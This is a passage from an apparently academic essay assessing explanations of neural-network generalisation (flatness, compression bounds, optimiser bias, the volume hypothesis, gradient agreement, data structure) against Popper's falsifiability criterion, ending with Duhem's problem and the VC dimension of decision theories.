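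Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.1. The network's test error fell as the training set grew. But when they projected each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the projected points, even after training on about 60,000 points. They conjecture that training finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities near the training data, which rarely affect new examples.

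These cases refute the claim that uniform convergence can explain every network that generalises, but two artificial tasks do not show that it fails for photographs. The argument also applies only to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, though existing techniques produce bounds of this kind. In the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan allows that uniform convergence may still work when engineers add an explicit penalty on large weights.

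In classification, uniform convergence is known to be necessary for learning, which some learning theorists might raise as an objection. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) answers that this theorem concerns whether a problem is learnable whatever the source of the data, so it does not imply that uniform convergence explains one algorithm's success on one source.

### Comparing measures on thousands of networks

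Researchers usually tested a proposed measure on a handful of networks, where it is easy to be misled. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. This gave 2,187 combinations for CIFAR10, and repeated runs and a second set of images supplied the remaining networks. They stopped training each network at about the same level of fit, since otherwise the fit alone could have predicted the gap.

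They then checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as their gaps. A rank correlation of 1 means the network with the higher value always has the larger gap, −1 means it always has the smaller gap, and 0 means the value and the gap are unrelated.

A measure can score well overall by tracking just one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that recorded network depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.362. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which lowers that measure's score to 0.11.

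| Measure | All pairs of networks | Average with one setting changed | Worst of the seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 (depth) |
| Overall size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 (dropout) |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 (dropout) |
| Spectral bound, based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 (depth) |
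| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.049 (learning rate) |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | −0.593 (dropout) |
| Standard PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.086 (width) |
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 (dropout) |
| The true gap with random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.360 (width) |

The number of weights correlated negatively with the generalisation gap because deeper networks nearly always had the smaller gap. The spectral bound did even worse. This surprised Jiang and colleagues because the bound comes from a theorem meant to improve on counting weights. Margins predicted the gap well when only depth changed, but when only dropout changed, networks with narrower margins tended to generalise better, contrary to the margin explanation.

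The best measure in the table, a form of sharpness, ordered about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. When only one setting changed at a time, it did slightly better than the true gap with about 2 percentage points of noise added. This evidence would have given a researcher good reason to keep working on flatness.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging, arguing that a theory should hold under all the conditions it is meant to cover. They instead looked for the conditions under which each measure did worst. They made about 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures, changing one setting at a time and training each network ten times from different random starts. Every measure had at least one change for which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

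Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a theory with a few exceptions can still be useful. Their standard may seem too strict for such theories, but they use it to find where a theory stops holding. One measure related to flatness did well when network depth increased from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. An average would have hidden this failure, and also that almost all the measure's failures with depth came from CIFAR10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

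They also found that many comparisons could not test a measure's predictions, because changing the width usually had too little effect on the error to detect. Only 328 of their 4,000 comparisons of width showed a difference that stood out from random variation.

### Flatness as a necessary or sufficient condition

The idea behind flatness is that a network which has memorised accidents in its training data needs precisely tuned weights, so slight changes to them ruin the fit, while a network that has found a broad regularity should tolerate such changes. Someone who appeals to flatness may be making either of two claims, neither of which entails the other. One is that flatness is sufficient for generalisation, which rules out flat solutions that generalise badly. The other is that it is necessary, which rules out sharp solutions that generalise well.

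In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised an objection to the claim that flatness is necessary for good generalisation. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1. Adding 0.01 to the second weight changes the product of the weights from 1 to 1.01 in the first network, but from 1 to 1.1 in the second. The second network is sharper, yet both generalise equally well because they compute the same function.

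We can avoid this by measuring each change relative to the size of the weight. Raising the second weight by 1 percent raises the product by 1 percent in both networks. The best measure in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues works this way. The revision led to new predictions about thousands of networks, and many of those predictions were correct, so it is not ad hoc in Popper's sense.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, raise a different objection, that sharpness partly reflects the function a network has to learn and need not be a sign of memorisation. When they tightened the boundary between the categories in artificial two-category tasks, they found that the solutions could become sharper even when the networks generalised perfectly.

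There is also evidence against the claim that flatness is sufficient for generalization. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that small networks with a single number as input can fit any training labels, even random ones, with a solution that is as flat as we like. The solution is flat because the network's scores are so extreme that changing the weights slightly barely changes the loss.

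But in the experiments, gradient descent did not end at such solutions, especially with many training examples. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, flatness can ensure generalisation within certain regions of the data. This claim is narrower than the original, but it specifies where it applies.

Researchers still disagree about whether flatness is necessary for generalization, which may be partly because they use different measures of flatness. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) argues that it is necessary. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) considers sharpness and complexity together. Joint explanations are easier to defend because one quantity can make up for the failures of the other. To keep them testable, researchers would have to fix how much each quantity counts before looking at the test errors.

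### Short descriptions and language models

Compression offers another way to avoid counting all the functions a network could represent. Before seeing any data, we could give every possible network a code, with shorter codes for those we find more plausible. If training ends at a network whose code is B bits long, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error exceeds its training error by at most

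√((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The guarantee now depends on the length of one code instead of the size of the whole class. Uncompressed, the weights of Zhang and colleagues' network take up about 52.8 million bits. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.5 with 50,000 images would require compressing the network to about 36,000 bits, or roughly two pages of plain text. For a gap of at most 0.1, it would have to be compressed to about 1,400 bits.

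PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this from a single network to a probability distribution over networks. Researchers choose one distribution before training and another afterwards, and the penalty grows with the distance between them. If the solution is flat, the second distribution can be broad without increasing the training error much, which usually lowers the penalty.

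Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method in 2017 to obtain a bound below 100 percent for a small network trained on MNIST. But the bound applies to a network that draws its weights at random each time someone uses it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that most later successes have a similar limitation. One well-known result for the language model LLaMA 2 covers only a version that stores each weight in 2 bits, so the guarantee may not hold for the original.

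Zhang and Louis examined some of the tightest compression bounds and doubt that they explain anything. Such a bound adds the compressed network's training error to a penalty for the network's complexity. As the training set grew, the training error rose towards the compressed network's test error, while the complexity measure behind the penalty hardly changed on either CIFAR10 or MNIST. The measure therefore did not reflect what a network gains from more data, and the bound was apparently close to the true error largely because compression had damaged the network. A standard PAC-Bayes measure, among the most respected of its kind, gave almost the same values for CIFAR10 and MNIST, although CIFAR10 is much harder.

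Some bounds for language models are now non-vacuous, but even these rule out little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound from the internal features a model uses. It measures error in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. For GPT-2 Small, the bound was 14.84 bits, compared with a measured error of 7.37 bits and an error of 15.62 bits for guessing at random among all the model's tokens.

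The bound guarantees that the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, at least about 1.7 times the probability that random guessing would. On the data used to compute the bound, the measured figure was about 300 times. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the guarantee is about 21 times and the measured figure about 3,000 times. With 32,000 examples instead of 200,000, the bound for GPT-2 Small rose to 20.11 bits, which is too high to guarantee better performance than random guessing.

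Other researchers have reduced the number of things a bound has to cover. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error from choosing among prompts, the written instructions given to a model. The bound still needs a prior that favours plausible prompts, because there are so many possible ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is about models that learn from rewards for checkable answers.

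Valle-Pérez and Louis's own bound has done better on their list of tests. It depends on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound changed in the right way with the data, the training set size and the architecture, and it was reasonably close to the true error.

However, the bound does not reflect differences between optimisers, because its calculation uses no information about training. Valle-Pérez and Louis also compute it by replacing the network with a mathematical idealisation of an extremely wide one. A critic could say that the bound therefore describes the idealisation and not the network that engineers use. Zhang and Louis accept this limitation and suggest checking whether the bound still tracks the error in tasks where real networks outperform the idealisation.

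### Whether the boldest claims taught the most

Bold claims about these quantities failed early while cautious ones survived, but this is not evidence for Popper's rule of preferring the more falsifiable hypothesis. Any evidence that refutes a cautious claim also refutes every bolder claim that entails it. For example, evidence against "sharpness orders most pairs of networks correctly" would also refute "sharpness orders every pair correctly", so the bolder claim could not have survived longer.

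Researchers learned much more from some of these refutations than from others. The number of weights is the easiest of these quantities to test, since nobody has to train a network to compute it. Yet when Jiang and colleagues found that it predicted the wrong direction, they noted that this only confirmed what was already widely known. Researchers learned much more from the failure of the norms, because theorists had taken them seriously enough to build a series of bounds on them. That failure also led Nagarajan and Kolter to ask whether uniform convergence itself was at fault. This fits the earlier calculation of expected information, in which we learn little from testing a bold claim if we already expect it to fail.

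The rule is less useful for choosing which kind of theorem to pursue. It favours tighter bounds, because a bound of 40 percent rules out more outcomes than a bound of 90 percent, at least if we assume that the training data and new data come from the same source. But the tightest bounds in the audit by Zhang and Louis seem to reveal more about the compression method than about why the original networks generalise.

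A vague claim can be productive too. The loose idea that flat solutions tend to generalise led to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights whose neighbours also fit the data well. Zhang and Louis report that it typically improves accuracy. Researchers might not have found the method if they had dropped the idea as soon as someone refuted its strongest version. However, the method's success does not show that it works because of flatness, since it may also change other things about the network.

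The rule seems most useful to someone who has already decided which quantity to study. A claim that sharpness predicts generalisation on average could still hold despite the failure Dziugaite and colleagues found between four layers and five. Someone who had claimed that it does so at every depth would have had to explain that failure, and would have known where to start.

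## Explanations that name a cause

Small weights or a flat solution may go with good generalisation, but that does not explain how training arrives at them. The cause may be the optimiser, how common good solutions are, or the structure of the data. Training may also pick up what many examples share because their gradients point the same way. Researchers can test each explanation by removing the supposed cause, keeping the rest of the training as similar as they can, and checking whether the network still does well on new images.

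### What the optimiser prefers

When many settings of a network's weights fit the training data, the one it reaches depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls an optimiser's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others its implicit bias, because it isn't written into the training objective. Many researchers believe this bias is a key reason why networks generalise.

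The model that predicts a flat's price from its floor area, entered twice, shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose the price in thousands of euros equals the area in square metres, so that any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step, because the two entries are identical. It therefore stops at 0.5 and 0.5 rather than at 1,001 and −1,000, which fit equally well. If someone then enters a new flat of 70 square metres as 70 and 71, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a price of 70.5, while 1,001 and −1,000 give −930. The bias towards small, equal weights helps here because people make typing errors.

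An explanation of this kind fails if an optimiser without the preference produces networks that generalise just as well. In the best-known version, the preference comes from randomness. Each small batch of images is a random sample, so each step deviates slightly from the direction that the whole training set would give. Many researchers thought these deviations move a network out of poor solutions.

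### Training without randomness

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR10 without random batches, computing every step from all 50,000 training images. The table gives the percentage of held-out images the network labelled correctly.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
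| Random batches of 128 images, usual settings | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| All images at once, usual settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| All images, longer training with an adjusted learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with a limit on the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a penalty on large gradients and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| The same, with the penalty computed over smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68 |

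The 20-point gap in the first two rows is weaker evidence for randomness than it looks. Without random batches, the usual settings gave the network far fewer training steps, and it also fit the training images poorly. When Geiping and colleagues trained for longer and limited the gradients, the network reached about the same training loss as with random batches. It still mislabelled about 6 percent of the held-out images, compared with about 4 percent with random batches, so a worse fit to the training images cannot explain the remaining difference.

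Mathematicians had shown that gradient descent with small batches behaves approximately as if its objective included a penalty on large gradients within each batch. Geiping and colleagues added this penalty explicitly to full-batch training, computing it over fixed blocks of images, and it closed the accuracy gap with ordinary training on random batches. When they added it to ordinary training as well, accuracy hardly changed (95.81 percent), as we would expect if random batches already had the same effect.

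These runs still used randomly flipped and cropped copies of the photographs. To remove that randomness too, the researchers made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Training on all of them at once gave 95.11 percent, compared with 95.20 percent for random batches.

The experiment refutes the claim that networks need random batches to generalise well, but not the broader claim that the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions matters. If anything, it supports that claim, because accuracy matched that of ordinary training only after the researchers explicitly added one such bias back.

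### Why most solutions might be good ones

According to the volume explanation, the optimiser needs no such preference. Suppose we draw all the weights at random many times and keep only the networks that fit the training data. Suppose also that one setting in a million labels every possible image correctly, and all the others get 10 percent wrong. Each of the others has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.005, of fitting 50 training images, so the bad networks we keep outnumber the good ones by about 5,000 to one. With 200 training images, that probability falls to about 7 in ten billion, and the good networks outnumber the bad ones by about 1,400 to one.

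The argument works only if good settings make up a large enough share of all settings. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that they do if a small network can explain the data. A large network can contain the small one, and each small-network solution corresponds to a great many settings of the large network. The weights that feed the small network's units must stay close to particular values, but most of the others can vary freely because they feed units that have almost no influence on the output.

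Suppose the small network has d layers of w units, the large one has D layers of W units, and there are n training examples. Madhow and Wang prove that a randomly chosen large network that fits the examples will very probably have an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the small network has 3 layers of 10 units and the large one has 10 layers of 1,000, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The guarantee depends far less on the size of the large network than a classical bound would.

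The condition about a small network makes the explanation depend on the data. No small network fits 50,000 random labels, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee there. The theorem is less useful when only some labels are wrong. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, the bound is roughly that share multiplied by the width of the network. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, but the networks in the random-label experiment still learned a good deal from much more heavily corrupted data.

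### Guessing the weights

Researchers can test the volume explanation by replacing gradient descent with random search. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight of a small image network at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network labelled all the training images correctly, a method they call guess and check. The network had to distinguish two categories of either handwritten digits or CIFAR10 photographs, given between 2 and 32 training images.

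The network had more than 10,000 weights, more than enough to fit so few images. Some settings of these weights labelled every training image correctly but all 10,000 test images wrongly. Even so, Chiang and colleagues found that the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent.

They compared only networks with a similar training loss. They measured the loss after rescaling the weights in each layer, because enlarging the weights of a network that labels the training images correctly can lower its loss. If they hadn't matched the networks by loss, gradient descent would have looked much better, because most of the guessed networks had a higher loss. The result suggests that gradient descent helps mainly by reaching a lower loss, and that it has little advantage among networks with the same loss. It doesn't show that a typical network that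 labels the training images correctly is as good as a trained one.

Guess and check is feasible only for tiny training sets. If a random network labeled each image by coin toss, only about one network in four billion would label 32 images correctly. For larger sets, Chiang and colleagues used other methods without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time, and again found similar accuracy. They acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume explanation, because a step-by-step search may well have biases of its own.

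*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) makes a more detailed comparison, estimating how often training ends at each function and how often random weights give the same function, counting only random networks that make no training errors. The two probabilities correlate closely, and a tiny fraction of the possible functions accounts for most of the results under both methods. The paper concludes that gradient descent is not the primary source of the networks' preference for simple functions, though it allows for smaller effects of the optimiser. Those effects could still matter to an engineer. These probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, so the two methods could agree well overall and still differ several-fold on an individual function.

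Later results are mixed, especially on whether larger networks have better solutions by volume. Chiang and colleagues found that guessed networks improved as they became wider. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also compared random and trained networks on small training sets, but they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. In their experiments, extra depth harmed random and trained networks alike. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices, and proves that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. This conflicts with Chiang and colleagues' result on width and Peleg and Hein's on depth, but the settings differ enough that all the results may be correct.

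Training set size may explain part of the conflict. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* observes that two sets of experiments, one against the explanation and one for it, used training sets of different sizes. In the example with one good setting in a million, increasing the training set from 50 to 200 images reversed the result.

Indirect evidence also supports the volume explanation. Researchers can deliberately produce bad solutions by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites experiments in which these solutions occupied a much smaller volume than the ones that training normally finds. The explanation predicts this difference, but the difference does not show that volume is why training finds good solutions.

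### Gradients that agree

In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Satrajit Chatterjee and Piotr Zielinski look for the cause in the individual steps of gradient descent. Each training example has its own gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would alter the error on that example fastest. Gradient descent follows the average of these gradients. Gradients that agree across many examples reinforce each other in that average, while a gradient that points its own way usually adds little to it. The weights therefore change most in directions that help many examples at once.

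Their toy problem has five examples and a linear model with six weights. Each example has one feature of its own, and all five share a sixth. The model trains on four of the examples, starting with all weights at zero. Ignoring signs, each training example pushes up the weight of its own feature and the weight of the shared one. The shared weight receives four pushes instead of one, so it grows four times as fast. Since the two weights must add up to 1 for each training example, training ends with 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each training example's own feature. The model then gives the fifth example a score of 0.8, where the right answer is 1.

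If we remove the shared feature, the model can still fit the four training examples by putting a weight of 1 on each one's own feature. It has memorised them, and it gives the fifth example a score of 0. The same model, trained with the same optimiser, generalises with the shared feature and memorises without it, as networks do with true and random labels.

Agreement also makes the result stable, meaning it doesn't depend much on any one example. Removing one of the four training examples would lower the final shared weight from 0.8 to 0.75. Learning theorists have proved that stable methods generalise.

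Researchers can test the explanation by suppressing the directions that only a few examples support, for instance by replacing the average gradient with the median. In the toy example, only one of the four gradients affects each private weight, so the median change to that weight is zero. Only the shared weight changes, ending at 1, and the model gets the fifth example exactly right. Without a shared feature, the median is zero everywhere and the model learns nothing. If the explanation holds for real networks, a similar change should reduce memorisation and improve generalisation. Chatterjee and Zielinski report that it does, and that their measure of agreement takes very different values on real and random data in several image networks. The explanation would be wrong if networks generalised well even when the gradients of their training examples hardly agreed.

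Chatterjee and Zielinski make a claim about networks trained by gradient descent, so results about networks found by guess and check, which uses no gradients, cannot contradict it. The fact that guessed networks also generalise does count against the stronger claim that networks generalise *only* because gradients agree. It is also awkward for Chatterjee and Zielinski, who argue that generalisation is such a broad phenomenon that it needs an equally general explanation.

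They also accept that nobody can guarantee stability without knowing the data. Photographs must have something in common that makes their gradients agree.

### What photographs have in common

Batterman and Woodward try to identify it. They draw on work from the 1990s by Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. When they averaged the brightness over blocks of up to 32 by 32 pixels, which is like zooming out, the distribution of contrast kept the same shape. Ruderman later turned every pixel pure black or pure white, and an exponent that describes how contrast depends on the level of detail changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

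Ruderman reproduced this pattern with a simple model in which grey cardboard shapes fall at random and partly cover one another. Brightness varies little within a shape and jumps at its edge, whatever the shape's size. We can therefore estimate whether two pixels belong to the same object by comparing them. Batterman and Woodward argue that a network needs correlations among three or more pixels to tell whether the object is a cat or a dog. For instance, triples of pixels began to separate handwritten sevens from fours, while pairs did so less well.

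They think that networks learn these correlations in order, starting with the simplest. Their evidence comes from Maria Refinetti and colleagues, who studied a single artificial neuron as it learned to separate two rectangular clouds of points with a straight line. At first the line depended only on the centre of each cloud. It then turned to account for how widely the points were spread. Later it turned still closer to the best position, reflecting finer details of the clouds' shape.

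Refinetti and colleagues also trained full networks on altered copies of CIFAR10. One copy kept only the average and pairwise correlations of the real images, and others kept progressively more. If networks learn the simplest statistics first, a network trained on a copy should initially do as well on real images as one trained on the real images themselves, then fall behind once the other network begins to use statistics the copy lacks. A difference from the start would count against the idea. Batterman and Woodward consider the results somewhat preliminary but supportive. The results support only one part of the explanation, because they concern which statistics networks use and in what order.

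The other part is that networks do well *because* photographs have this structure. This is certainly false if the structure is smoothness between neighbouring pixels and the network connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer, with random starting weights. Such a network treats all positions alike, so its expected performance stays the same if we rearrange the pixels of every image in the same random way, even though neighbouring pixels no longer have similar brightness. The same pixels still vary together from their new positions, and Batterman and Woodward could say that the network relies on those correlations. A convolutional network, which processes small patches of an image, should do much worse on the rearranged images.

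### Whether networks do worse on tables

Batterman and Woodward draw a riskier prediction from their account. Ordinary tables, such as a bank's customer records, lack the structure of photographs, so networks that suit photographs should do worse on them. Researchers usually test this by comparing the networks with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions about single columns, such as whether a customer's income is above 30,000 euros. Comparing error rates on tables and photographs would not test the prediction, because a table may contain too little information to predict anything.

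Evidence for the prediction already existed when the account was published. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared networks with tree-based methods on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 examples, and the trees did better. When the researchers smoothed out the relation between the columns and the answer, the trees did worse while the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the networks had not been fitting the irregular part of the relation. When the researchers replaced the columns with random mixtures of all the columns, the networks overtook the trees. Both results fit the view that each method succeeds where its built-in biases match the data.

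In January 2025, Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues published results for TabPFN, a neural network for tables. They trained it on millions of artificial tables, which a program generated from many different patterns of cause and effect. Given a new table with some answers missing, TabPFN fills them in without further changes to its weights. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods, including trees, did after four hours of tuning.

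This refutes the claim that no neural network can match tree-based models on tabular data. Batterman and Woodward made a more limited claim, about networks "as currently configured". They can reply that TabPFN does well because training on artificial tables gave it inductive biases that suit tabular data. The reply is reasonable, since their main idea was always that a model's inductive biases have to match the data.

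But the account stays testable only if we can say in advance which preferences a network has. For example, researchers could train the same network on artificial tables in which all relations are smooth. If the matching account is right, the network should lose much of its advantage on real tables that contain abrupt jumps. If it did equally well, the content of the artificial tables would not explain its advantage, and the reply would fail.

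TabPFN also does not test the narrower prediction that a network trained from scratch on a given table will do worse than trees. TabPFN does not use gradient descent to fit the new table, so gradient descent's preference for smooth functions cannot do harm there. Other results do cast doubt on the prediction. In TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues introduced in 2025, boosted trees (in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones) still ranked among the strong methods. But ordinary networks had caught up when researchers gave them more computing time and averaged the predictions of several networks, and pretrained models like TabPFN did best on small datasets.

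So the evidence refutes the broad version of the prediction and weakens the narrow one. A defender could say that averaging several networks makes up for biases that do not suit tables. That claim would need its own test, such as checking whether averaging helps most on the tables with the most abrupt jumps.

### Trying to rank the explanations

To compare what the explanations forbid, we have to state each as a claim that some finding could refute:

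- Optimiser: gradient descent finds networks that generalise much better than most others that fit the training data equally well.
- Volume: most networks that fit the data equally well generalise about as well as the ones gradient descent finds.
- Gradient agreement: networks trained by gradient descent generalise only if the gradients of different examples agree.
- Data structure: networks generalise only if the data have a structure, specified in advance, that matches their preferences.

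| Finding | Optimiser | Volume | Gradient agreement | Data structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random networks that fit do as well as trained ones | refutes | – | – | – |
| Random networks that fit do much worse than trained ones | – | refutes | – | – |
| A trained network generalises although the gradients hardly agree | – | – | refutes | – |
| Networks do as well after researchers remove the structure | – | – | – | refutes |

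Each finding refutes only one claim, so the subclass relation cannot rank any two of the claims by falsifiability. The rule of preferring the more falsifiable hypothesis therefore gives no reason to test one of these explanations before another.

Only the claims about the optimiser and volume contradict each other, and only for the same network and data. Volume might be enough for a small network with plenty of data, while a very wide one might also need the optimiser's effect. The other explanations are compatible with both and may describe different stages of one process. For example, photographs may have regularities that a small network can capture, which would make good solutions common. The same regularities could align the gradients of different photographs and lead gradient descent towards those solutions.

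A researcher might prefer an explanation that covers other kinds of model as well as neural networks. Linear models can also show double descent, and some fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. A mild bias towards some functions over others, which the data can override, is enough to produce this without excluding any function. An explanation based on such biases is more universal than one that relies on something peculiar to neural networks. By Popper's standard this counts in its favour, provided that its supporters specify the biases before they see how well the models do.

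The subclass relation does rank versions of one explanation. "Networks generalise well only because random batches lead them to good solutions" entails "networks generalise well only because of some preference in their training". The claim about random batches is therefore more falsifiable, and Geiping and colleagues could refute it by removing that one ingredient. The test was worthwhile because many researchers believed the claim, and its failure pointed to the penalty on large gradients as what mattered. Nobody could have refuted the claim about "some preference" with one such experiment, because there is always another preference to consider.

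The rule also ranks any combination of these explanations above its parts. One such combination is the claim that volume, gradient agreement and data structure are all necessary. But if its predictions failed, researchers would not know which part to give up. They would have to vary one cause at a time, which means testing the less falsifiable claims separately.

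## Falsifiable in logic but hard to test in practice

Researchers could refute the volume explanation by drawing weights at random and finding that the networks that fit the training data do badly on new images. However, this search is feasible only for tiny training sets. If random networks guessed among the ten categories of CIFAR10, only about one in 10^50,000 would fit all the training images, so researchers could not carry out the test on that dataset in practice.

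A theory's degree of falsifiability depends only on what the theory forbids, so it stays the same unless the theory changes. Practical testability depends on whether scientists have the instruments, money and time to look for what the theory forbids, so it can change from one decade to the next. Popper gives the example of Einstein's equivalence principle, which implies that the pull of gravity on a body is proportional to its resistance to acceleration. Many conceivable observations would contradict the principle. Loránd Eötvös looked for one, and Robert Dicke later refined his experiments, but the principle passed every test.

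Popper's advice to prefer the theories that can be most severely tested could refer to testability in logic or in practice. He measures testability by content, which makes it a matter of logic. But a scientist planning next year's experiments needs to know what she can test in practice.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Even an easy test may not show which claim is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists can derive a prediction from a theory only with auxiliary assumptions, and the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine later argued for a similar view. To predict where Uranus will be next month, for example, astronomers need Newton's laws, but they must also assume that they know the masses of the other planets, that no unknown planet is nearby and that their telescopes are accurate. If the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the theory or at least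 one of the assumptions is false.

How much a failed prediction should count against a theory depends on how far we trust the assumptions used to derive it. Suppose an astronomer gives the theory a probability of 0.8 and the assumptions a probability of 0.6, treats the two as independent, and expects the prediction to fail if either is false. If it fails, the theory's probability falls only to 0.62, while the assumptions' probability falls to 0.23. Had she given the assumptions a probability of 0.99, the theory's probability would have fallen to 0.04. A theory that rules out a result can therefore lose little probability when that result occurs, if the assumptions are doubtful.

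Popper accepted the logical point from the start, though he would not have used these probabilities. He wrote in 1934 that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". He listed four ways to save a theory from an unwelcome result: adding an ad hoc hypothesis, changing the definitions, doubting the experimenter and doubting the theorist's reasoning. Logic can't rule out any of them, so he proposed rules of method that forbid them.

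He lets scientists add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more falsifiable. They must then treat the result as a new system and ask whether it would be a real advance. He makes an exception for harmless assumptions about single events, such as assuming that a measurement nobody can repeat was an error.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Popper's example of a permissible way to rescue a theory from contrary evidence. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Astronomers who later proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit were following the same rule, since other people could look for Vulcan too, but it did not exist. Scientists can use the rule to judge whether a rescue could fail, but not to predict which rescue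 will succeed.

It can also be hard to see whether a hypothesis added to save a theory has testable consequences. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light, but did not find the expected effect. To explain this, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects contract in the direction of their motion through the ether. Popper originally called this an unsatisfactory auxiliary hypothesis with no falsifiable consequences. After the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was wrong, Popper admitted the mistake but still considered the hypothesis less testable than special relativity.

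Refutation is still possible despite Duhem's problem. Ernest Rutherford had accepted J. J. Thomson's model, in which positive charge is spread throughout the atom. Then Rutherford's students Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at very thin gold leaf and found that about one in 20,000 bounced back. Rutherford compared this to firing a fifteen-inch shell at tissue paper and seeing it come back. Popper notes that Thomson's model did not logically rule out the result, but Rutherford and Niels Bohr still concluded that they needed another theory, and Rutherford proposed one in which the positive charge sits in a small nucleus. Popper adds that scientists usually accept a refutation only when someone proposes a better theory.

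### How much data a refutation may need

One measure of how hard a theory is to test is the amount of data needed to make a refutation possible. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, apply this measure to theories of how people choose between uncertain payoffs. They imagine a theorist who gives someone a questionnaire of choices between two bets and announces that all the answers fit her theory. A journal editor suspects that she picked questions for which any answers would have fit.

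The editor's suspicion is justified only if the questionnaire is short enough. Here, a theory's VC dimension is the length of the longest questionnaire it can fit whatever the answers are. For any longer questionnaire, at least one set of answers would refute the theory, no matter which questions the theorist chose.

Basu and Echenique compare three theories. In expected utility theory, people assign a probability to each way things could turn out and choose the bet with the higher average payoff. In the max–min theory, they consider several sets of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest average payoff across these sets. In Choquet expected utility theory, they give weights to events, but the weights need not add up as probabilities do. Expected utility theory is a special case of each of the other two, so by Popper's subclass relation, it is more falsifiable than both.

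The economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that distinguish between the theories. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under expected utility theory, the first choice requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires it to be less probable, so the two choices together refute the theory. Both of the other theories allow people to avoid bets with unknown odds.

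The table gives the length of the longest questionnaire that no answers could refute.

| Theory | 10 states of the world | 20 states of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | Between 252 and 1,025 | Between 184,756 and 1,048,577 |
| Max–min | No limit | No limit |

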